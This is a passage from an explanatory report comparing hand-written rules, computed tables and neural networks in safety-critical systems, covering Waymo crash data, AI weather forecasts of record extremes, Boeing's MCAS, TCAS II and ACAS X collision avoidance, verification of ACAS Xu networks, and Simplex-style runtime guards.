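|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
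| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Pooling the cities makes little difference here, though it can mislead when the two groups drive in different places. If human drivers had covered Waymo's mileage in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer. The researchers judged that the Waymo vehicle was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64.

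Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death (about three, compared with a predicted 58 for human drivers). To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo gives extra weight to driving in the districts where its cars drive most and adjusts for injury crashes that people do not report.

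How much safer Waymo appears than human drivers can depend heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is about 90 percent below the human rate Waymo uses, 6.71, and 47 percent below the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the wider urban area without Waymo's adjustments. Neither percentage is exact because the periods and areas differ, but Waymo has the lower crash rate in both comparisons.

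There are several other objections:

- Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage, so the IIHS analysis is independent but its data are not. Other robotaxi companies do not publish usable mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) complains that there is no common yardstick for safety claims.
- Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which flatters the injury figures but not the count of all crashes.
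- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober professional would be harder to beat. A New York group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymos have more serious crashes per mile than the city's for-hire cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is simply wrong, and Waymo notes that no public data allow a reliable comparison with ride-hailing drivers.
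- Neither analysis adjusts for time of day, and the cars have driven mostly in cities with good weather.

The most serious gap in the evidence is about deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, estimates that it will take a billion miles to find out how Waymo's fatalities compare with those of human drivers. This is plausible given the IIHS data, in which human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had only about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for fatalities.

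Even so, only a large error could erase a difference of two thirds. The figures describe the whole system, which includes radar, laser sensors, detailed maps, remote human helpers and a separate layer that checks the car's plans. They do not show how a car with hand-written perception would have done, because no such car has driven a comparable distance without a driver. A city that insisted on hand-written perception would probably have to rely on human drivers and accept about three times as many crashes.

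### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting is an exception to the usual contrast between simple rules and complicated learning. Physics-based forecasting programs solve equations that people wrote for the motion of the atmosphere, but the programs are vast and need a supercomputer. A learned forecasting model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather, and it can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Most learned models still rely on a physics-based system to estimate the current weather, which is their starting point.

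Learned weather models now beat physics-based ones on many average scores. Extremes are a harder test because a record-breaking temperature is outside what the model has seen for that place and time of year. Learned systems can also fail badly when conditions change. The National Academies describe racing drones that learned to beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions when the track changed slightly.

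Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found a similar weakness when they compared three leading AI models with HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their test included 162,751 local heat records from 2020 alone. HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models also fell further short when records were broken by larger margins, as if their predictions were capped.

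Two papers from October 2026 argue that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the local record is 40. The forecast that minimises squared error is the average, 39, which never breaks the record. A single physics-based run will give 42 about half the time, so it will predict about the right number of records, but it may contain no more information about tomorrow than the average does.

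A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its past errors. The middle columns show the reduction in error scores for forecasts three days ahead.

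| Forecast | All temperatures | Whether a heat record falls | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics with correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics alone | – | – | 39–45% |

The physics ensemble completely missed about two records in five. A modest statistical correction removed most of those misses, but the corrected ensemble then predicted about 40 percent too many records. The AI ensembles predicted close to the right number. A weather service that cannot run a new AI model could still get much of the benefit by correcting its physics ensemble.

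*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on forecasts of heat, cold and wind two to ten days ahead. All four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records. They cut the error score for heat records by 18 to 34 percent two days ahead, but by only 2 to 10 percent ten days ahead. Results for wind were mixed. The smallest AI model did 29 percent worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead, and two of the others lost their lead on the most extreme winds at ten days.

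About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on two-day heat records came from occasions when no record was broken, so the model was mainly better at avoiding false alarms. That is valuable because people stop listening to warnings that keep proving wrong. But in the 28 cases where heat exceeded the old record by the widest margin, its error was 18 percent larger than the physics ensemble's. Twenty-eight cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave, are too few to show whether the model is generally worse at forecasting such extremes.

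The results also depend on which estimate of past weather the forecasts are scored against. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, the reconstruction on which most of the AI models were trained. When they switched to ECMWF's operational analysis, three of the four AI models generally did worse than physics-based forecasts on heat that only just broke the record, though most did better again on more extreme heat. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis throughout and still found that the AI models did better. They report that weather station measurements confirmed this.

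The newest evidence favours AI ensembles for heat warnings a few days ahead, and it no longer supports the general claim that learned models cannot forecast events more extreme than any on record. Forecasters have good reason to keep the physics model for damaging winds. Both October papers compare ensembles for 2022 only, and neither tests wind gusts.

### Boeing's MCAS and its single sensor

Simple rules can also fail in jobs that suit them. Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. A vane on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tail surface to bring the nose down. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March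 2019, which killed 346 people.

The condition that triggered MCAS was about as simple as the boiler threshold, and an engineer could have proved that the program followed its specification. In both crashes, the first problem was the input. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two vanes on any flight, and that vane gave a false high reading.

Suppose, for illustration, that a vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would then have about nine false activations a year. If MCAS acted only when both vanes agreed, a false activation would require both vanes on one aircraft to fail in the same hour. If the vanes failed independently, that would happen about once in 11,000 years across the fleet. Ice or a maintenance mistake could affect both vanes, so the real improvement would be smaller, but still very large.

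The rule itself was also faulty because it let MCAS push the nose down again after the pilots corrected it. MCAS kept doing so for as long as the false reading continued. Limiting how often it could act would have made a false reading much less dangerous.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar fault and switch off the tail motor within seconds, an assumption that a proof about the program could not have tested. But the same bad reading set off several other warnings at once, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS before the first crash.

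Replacing the threshold with a neural network would not have helped if the network had relied on the same vane. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by comparing the two vanes, keeping the system off when they disagree, and letting it act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. The new rule is more complicated than the original, but a person can still understand it. A designer looking for the simplest rule that worked in normal flight would have left out these safeguards, which matter most when a sensor fails.

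## Do rules, a computed table or neural networks keep aircraft apart best?

Aircraft collision avoidance is a useful comparison because engineers have built it with three different technologies. When two aircraft are about to collide, the system tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The version on airliners today follows hand-written rules. Its designated successor looks up the answer in a computed table, and researchers have trained neural networks to imitate a similar table for drones.

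### TCAS II and its growing rules

The rule-based system is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Congress made it compulsory on airliners in American airspace after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. TCAS II uses radio to get the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft from their transponders. It can alert pilots to look out for another aircraft (a traffic advisory) or instruct them how to avoid it (a resolution advisory).

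The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains the logic in a booklet on version 7.1. The main quantity is tau, an estimate of the seconds left until the two aircraft are closest:

$$\tau = 3600 \times \frac{\text{distance in nautical miles}}{\text{closing speed in knots}}$$

An aircraft 3 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots has a tau of 22.5 seconds. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the threshold is 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 for a resolution advisory, so this aircraft passes the test for both. It must also pass a similar test on altitude to trigger either advisory. The thresholds increase with altitude, reaching 48 and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet.

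Tau alone would not trigger an alert for an aircraft half a mile away and closing at 20 knots, because its tau is 90 seconds, but a slight turn could bring it dangerously close. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, which is 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at this height.

To choose an advisory, TCAS II projects a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves the required separation. Many more rules deal with sensor errors, several intruders at once, and when to strengthen or reverse an advisory.

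The rules changed as airlines gained experience. Version 6.04a, in 1993, reduced nuisance alerts at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off. Version 7.0, approved in 1997, made many changes, including a filter for aircraft that would pass safely to one side. Pilots had been straying from their assigned altitudes by much more than the expected 300 feet, which disrupted air traffic control.

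Version 7.1 of TCAS followed a near miss in Japan in 2001 and a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. At Überlingen, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction and descended as well. Reversing the two TCAS instructions would have saved them, but the logic did not allow it. Version 7.1 allows more reversals. It also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because pilots sometimes responded to the old wording by manoeuvring the wrong way.

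Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite an estimate that TCAS II cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But its rules have become difficult to change. Altering one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even small revisions need extensive analysis.

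False alarms are the other weakness. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that 51 percent of the resolution advisories recorded in the United States over several years came from aircraft flying normally with 500 feet of vertical separation.

### How ACAS X computes its table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended replacement. Its logic is a table, like the one for the boiler alarm. The table is computed from a description of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be.

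The description is a Markov decision process, like the model for scheduling handpump repairs. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The model gives the probability of each next state after each advisory, allowing for pilots who respond slowly and intruding aircraft that move unpredictably. It assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

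The computer then uses dynamic programming, which means starting from the moment of possible collision and working backwards. If s is the current state, a an advisory, c(a) its cost and s′ the next state, the expected cost of the advisory is

$$Q(s,a) = c(a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where V(s′) is the expected cost of acting as well as possible from s′ onwards.

In a toy version that can be solved by hand, the sky is divided into layers. Our aircraft will pass another in two steps, and they collide if they are then in the same layer. At each step without an advisory, our aircraft has a 50 percent chance of staying in its layer, a 25 percent chance of drifting up one layer and a 25 percent chance of drifting down one. After a "climb" advisory, it rises one layer 80 percent of the time and otherwise stays put. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and each step with an advisory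 carries a penalty of 10.

With one step left and both aircraft in the same layer, the penalty is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for waiting and 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 for climbing, so climbing is better. One layer above the intruder, the penalty is 25 for waiting and 10 for climbing. Two layers above, waiting has no penalty.

With two steps left, we use the best of those costs. If the aircraft are in the same layer, the sums are

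$$\text{wait: } 0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 10 = 20$$

$$\text{climb: } 10 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 30 = 24$$

so the system should wait. The other layers work the same way, and descending is the mirror image below the intruder.

| Our position | One step left: wait / climb | Best | Two steps left: wait / climb | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer | 50 / 30 | Climb | 20 / 24 | Wait |
| One layer above | 25 / 10 | Climb | 12.5 / 12 | Climb |
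| Two layers above | 0 / 10 | Wait | 2.5 / 10 | Wait |

Waiting is better in the same layer, even though climbing is better from the layer above. An early climb from the same layer would usually need a second advisory, whereas waiting gives the aircraft an even chance of drifting apart first. In the real table, too, when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait and see which ends up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

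The result depends on the penalties assigned to each outcome. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting in the same layer with two steps left carries a penalty of 110 and climbing carries one of 60, so the system should advise a climb at once. Somebody still has to choose these penalties, which means judging how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one collision.

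An early version of the real table had up to 10 million states and took about 300 megabytes. A desktop computer could calculate it in about ten minutes, which was not feasible when engineers designed TCAS. In flight, the system looks up the table every second. When the aircraft's position is uncertain, the system averages the costs over the possible states. In the toy example, if our aircraft is equally likely to be in the same layer or one above, with two steps left, waiting has an average cost of 16.25 and climbing has an average cost of 18, so it should wait.

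### Fewer collisions and fewer alerts in simulation

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early ACAS X with TCAS in simulations based on radar data and models of American airspace. The probability of a near mid-air collision, as a fraction of the probability with no system, was 0.0896 with TCAS and 0.0480 with ACAS X, a reduction of about 46 percent. The remaining risk is 54 percent of the risk with TCAS, a figure the article mistakenly gives as the improvement in safety. The overall alert rate fell by 40 percent, although the change varied widely between types of encounter.

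| Encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned 500-foot vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Planned 1,000-foot vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways because its designers had not explicitly included them in the model. The quality of an optimised table depends on the model used to compute it. The designers also had to tune the system through six rounds of simulation and expert review, so the ten-minute calculation was a small part of the work. These are the developers' own results for a prototype, and they do not show how many collisions the system would prevent in service.

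On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS II gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no resolution advisory because a hand-written rule blocks these advisories below 900 feet during descent, to prevent nuisance alerts. Wagner (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier in a simulation of the accident.

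However, ACAS Xa keeps the same altitude limits, so installing it alone would not have given the crew an instruction to climb. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent. In that situation, changing one number in a simple rule could reduce the risk more than replacing the rest of the logic.

### What aircraft carry now

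TCAS II is still the standard equipment. According to Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), the agency has had a standard for approving ACAS Xa equipment since 2020 and stopped accepting new TCAS II applications in March 2022. As of September 2023, nobody had applied for certification under the new standard. American rules allowed either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1, but European rules still required TCAS II version 7.1.

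The NTSB (2026), which investigates American transport accidents, found in its final report on the Washington collision that no ACAS Xa hardware was available for that family of regional jets. The helicopter version was still in development. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on both new and existing aircraft. According to an article on the International Federation of Airworthiness website, ACAS X has already arrived in American airspace, but for airliners that is hard to reconcile with the official documents.

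A system can perform better in simulation and have an approved standard, yet take many years to reach aircraft. The simulated gains should not count as lives saved until airlines install the system.

### Squeezing the drone table into a network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its five possible advisories are a weak or strong turn to the left, a weak or strong turn to the right, and "clear of conflict", which means that no manoeuvre is needed. The system uses a separate table depending on which of the five it gave last. Each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes, so the five need about 4.7 gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory.

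Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. The best-known set has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters, almost the same size as the aftershock network. At about 53 kilobytes each, all 45 need about 2.4 megabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of the space the tables need. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks performed as well as the original table in simulation.

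Replacing the table with a neural network saves memory but makes verification harder. Anyone can look up what the table advises in a given state, but a network computes its answer from thousands of weights, and its inputs can take any value within a range. In 2017 researchers presented a program that could prove some properties of a network for all the inputs in such a range at once.

The program, *Reluplex* (2017), takes advantage of the network's simple units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which of the 300 units had positive inputs, the network would be a set of linear equations, and a standard method could determine whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. But there are 2^300 combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex starts without deciding which units have positive inputs, adjusts the values at any unit whose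 output is wrong for its input, and splits the problem into two cases only when necessary.

The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. For example, if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not output "clear of conflict". A proof of this property covers every such input in the specified range.

These proofs have since become a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the competition allowed only 116 seconds for each. Estimating how likely a violation is can still be slow. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports tests on these networks in which one existing method ran out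 of time on every case. The ACAS Xu networks are tractable, but they are tiny by current standards, and their five inputs have clear physical meanings.

### Proved properties and safe encounters

A network can be proved to have several properties and still copy the table poorly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the states where no manoeuvre was needed, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those that needed one.

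A network's average agreement with the table can be high even if the network is often wrong when a manoeuvre is needed. If 90 percent of states need no manoeuvre, a network that is right in 97 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest agrees with the table 93 percent of the time. The good simulation results from 2018 may still be correct, because a weak left turn in place of a strong one will often avoid the intruder too. But the agreement figures count that error the same as a turn in the wrong direction, which can cause a collision.

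The properties themselves may also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues tested all ten on the original tables and found that four failed for at least one previous advisory. Two of these failures are less surprising because the standard benchmark applies those properties to only one network each. For the other two, someone has to decide whether the table is wrong or the property requires something unnecessary for safe flight, because a proof cannot settle this.

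Another gap is that most of these properties cover only one answer at a time. Each advisory changes the drone's path and determines which network gives the next answer. If an intruder is straight ahead and the networks advise left, then right, then left again, every answer satisfies the rule against "clear of conflict", but the drone may fly almost straight into the intruder.

To rule this out, researchers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next advisory. They start with a set of possible positions and calculate, step by step, every position the aircraft could reach. Christensen and colleagues cite closed-loop proofs for simplified, open-source versions of the system. They also cite a comparison of verification tools that found none both complete and able to handle large problems. Any such proof still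 depends on assumptions about the sensors, the drone's response and the intruder's behaviour.

### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues also saved most of the memory without training anything, by converting each table into a binary decision diagram. This is a kind of flow chart made of yes-or-no questions about the state, with branches merged when they lead to the same answers. Large regions of each table contain the same advice, so many branches can be merged.

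| Form of ACAS Xu | Total size | Agreement with the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Five lookup tables | 4,720 MB | Exact |
| 45 neural networks | 2.4 MB | 57–70% where a manoeuvre is needed, in the five networks tested |
| Five decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | Exact |

The diagrams are about five times the size of the networks but still easily small enough for the flight computer. On a desktop computer, the diagrams took an average of 0.45 microseconds to produce a result, and the networks took 1.58. The researchers checked the resulting program against every entry in the tables. They could also prove properties that relate several variables, for example that no manoeuvre is needed when an intruder approaches from behind at a lower speed.

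The diagrams store only the best advisory, while the tables store a score for every advisory. ACAS Xu needs those scores to choose a manoeuvre when there are several intruders, so the diagrams work only for encounters with one. Christensen and colleagues instead keep the network and add a small table of the states it gets wrong. In a simplified horizontal system, this reduced the total size almost a thousandfold and gave the right answer at every grid point. However, a real aircraft will usually be between grid points, and checking the points does not prove what the network does between them.

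The decision-diagram program has about 1.5 million lines, so, like the boiler's long rule set, it is easier to verify than to understand. The ACAS X table is far larger than the TCAS rules, but engineers can recompute it after changing a penalty or a model, and Kochenderfer and colleagues say manufacturers can install the new table without changing any code. The networks' main advantage is that they need much less memory than the table, but they are harder to check. A designer who needs to save memory should try exact compression before training a network.

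## Can a simple component guard a learned one instead of replacing it?

In aircraft collision avoidance, rules, tables and networks were mostly alternatives for the same task. A designer can also keep a learned component and add a simple one that takes over when an accident is close. The simple component only has to prevent a crash, not drive the car or fly the aircraft well. This is a smaller task, and engineers can sometimes prove that the component does it. The component has to detect the danger in time and have a safe response available.

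### The parts of a Simplex design

Most of these designs descend from Simplex, Lui Sha's arrangement of a complex program with a simple backup. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- The high-performance controller runs the machine nearly all the time. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
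- The safe controller is simple, and often does no more than bring the machine to a halt.
- The monitor checks the state of the machine and determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes.

Nesti and colleagues built such a guard for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They ran the neural network and the safety functions under separate operating systems on one chip, so that a crash or cyber-attack on the network's side would not disable the safe controller.

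Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that once engineers have verified the monitor and the safe controller, they need not repeat that work when somebody retrains the network. The high-performance controller can even be a person. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose putting the same kind of layer around systems that use language and vision models, because they do not think the model itself should be the trusted core. They present a research agenda and have not yet tested a system.

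### The last safe moment to brake

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. The car has not crashed yet, but its state is already unsafe because no controller can prevent the crash.

The automatic brake from earlier, with a delay τ of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration a of 6 metres per second squared, needs 21.75 metres to stop a car travelling at 15 metres a second. If a lorry is standing 60 metres ahead, the car reaches the last safe point after (60 − 21.75)/15, or 2.55 seconds. Suppose the monitor switches half a second after that. The car is then 14.25 metres from the lorry and covers 3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 11.25 metres for braking. It hits the lorry at

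$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 11.25} \approx 9.5 \text{ metres a second}$$

or about 34 kilometres an hour.

A real monitor checks at intervals, so before passing on a command from the learned driver, it has to calculate whether the car could still stop from where it will be at the next check. With ten checks a second and the lorry 24 metres away, the car could still stop after one of two possible commands but not after the other.

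| Command from the learned driver | Position and speed at the next check | Distance needed to stop | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 22.50 m away at 15.0 m/s | 21.75 m | Pass it on |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 22.49 m away at 15.3 m/s | 22.57 m | Brake instead |

If the car starts in a state from which it can stop, this rule keeps it in such states. Either the learned driver's command leads to another such state, or the monitor brakes immediately, which works because the car can still stop. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned driver works.

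The monitor relies on an assumption about the road. If rain halves the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 40.5 metres, and a monitor still set to 6 will switch almost 19 metres too late. Engineers can set it for the worst road instead, but then the car brakes far too early on a dry one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this unnecessary caution. They calculate in advance which states each of several safe controllers can recover from under different conditions, and the monitor uses the results that fit the current conditions. They tested it on a physical robot with a learned controller, and the check took at most 4.13 milliseconds.

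Engineers must also choose when to return control to the learned controller. Returning it as soon as the danger passes can make the machine switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out its moving parts. Many designs therefore keep the safe controller running until a separate condition is met.

Braking works for a car because a stationary car is usually fairly safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its safe controller might fly it in a circle over clear ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that falls back to an orbit where it stays clear of another craft without using fuel. In each case, engineers need to find a state in which the machine can safely remain and a reliable way to reach it.

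### Detecting obstacles by geometry

The braking rule is only useful if something detects the lorry. If the monitor relies on the same learned detector as the driver, neither will react to an obstacle that the detector misses. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-wrote, gives the monitor its own simple detector.

The detector uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a vertical stack of laser beams. On flat road, each higher beam lands farther away at about the same height, while on a solid object it lands higher up at nearly the same distance. The program calculates the slope between neighbouring points and marks an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It does not classify obstacles, because the car should avoid hitting them whatever they are.

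The beams spread out with distance, and a low object far away can fit between two of them. Bansal and colleagues worked out how tall an object must be for the program to be certain of detecting it. At a distance x, the height y must satisfy

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the lidar and how high it sits on the car. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.03 and b is 0.12 metres. The program will then always detect an object 75 centimetres tall from 21 metres away, but one 42 centimetres tall only from 10 metres.

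The guarantee therefore implies a speed limit. If D is the distance at which detection is certain, solving the earlier formula for stopping distance gives a top speed of

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(a\tau)^2 + 2aD} - a\tau$$

With the braking figures from before, the limit is 14.7 metres a second for the taller object and 9.8 for the shorter one. Choosing the smallest obstacle that the car must avoid therefore also sets its top speed. The researchers' simulated car had faster reactions and better brakes, and its limit for avoiding the back of a saloon car was 17.71 metres a second, or about 40 miles an hour. That limit implies that detection was certain only within about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres.

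The limit was tested in 2,400 simulated runs, with ten runs for each combination of eight speeds, ten distances and three configurations. In one configuration, the obstacle was deleted from the learned detector's output. The guarded car then collided no more often than a car that braked from the first instant when it was below the limit, but more often when it was above it.

The researchers also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. Automatic scoring flagged 163 possible misses, which the researchers inspected by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that did not fit the object and the other ten to a single vehicle that the program had split into several boxes, so they counted no real misses. The result is encouraging, but the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames, so the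 7,565 obstacles amount to far fewer independent tests.

The guarantee has several gaps. The proof covers the step that separates the ground from obstacles, but not the later steps that group points into objects and filter out false alarms. Fog absorbs the laser light, and at the paper's typical values, the lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. The guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are still or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

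The guard also responds only to obstacles that the learned system has missed. If a deer jumps out and the learned system detects it, the guard does not intervene, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be the right choice if the alternative is swerving into other traffic, and a program that can only brake cannot compare the two.

### Letting the guard use learned lane information

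A guard that brakes for everything nearby will often stop needlessly for a car parked beside the lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the guard use the lane markings detected by the learned driver. The guard brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle if it is in the next lane, and otherwise ignores it.

The researchers compared three designs in a driving simulator. They recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if the driver had failed to detect it. They ran each design ten times with a static obstacle in the lane and ten times with one beside the lane.

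| Design | In lane: runs with a collision | In lane: routes finished | Beside lane: runs with a collision | Beside lane: routes finished | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Plain guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Guard with lane information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The unguarded car's ten collisions resulted from how the researchers injected the fault, so they do not indicate how often a learned driver misses obstacles. Neither guarded version finished the in-lane test, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, the researchers had the guard send the obstacle's position to the route planner, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

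If the two guards were equally good, a gap as wide as one route against seven would occur by chance only about one time in 50. The improvement is therefore probably real in this scenario, but the scenario was easy, with clear daylight, no traffic and working sensors.

The improvement also depends on correct lane detection, which the researchers assumed. Suppose that the learned driver misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes an accident, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle would cause one without a guard, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. The chances of an accident are then

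$$\text{plain guard: } f_1$$

$$\text{guard with lane information: } f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$$

$$\text{no guard: } f_1 + f_2 (1 - f_1)$$

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 20, 56 and 92 percent. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but with these invented values it is large. The extra risk matters less if the two errors rarely happen together.

Under the researchers' rule, the guard may use lane detection because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other. It may not use anything that the learned obstacle detector relies on, since one fault could then defeat both the guard and the detector. The rule is sensible, but it does not make the errors statistically independent. Lane and obstacle detection come from the same network and the same sensors, and low sun could spoil both at once.

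### Guards already in service

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The US Air Force had installed the system on its F-16s less than two years earlier.

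Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, uses a stored terrain map and one prepared manoeuvre. It continually predicts the path the jet would take if the manoeuvre began now, and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system contains no machine learning. It guards a human pilot, so its record is good evidence that the guard works, but not of how well a guard would work with a neural network.

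Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot had said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

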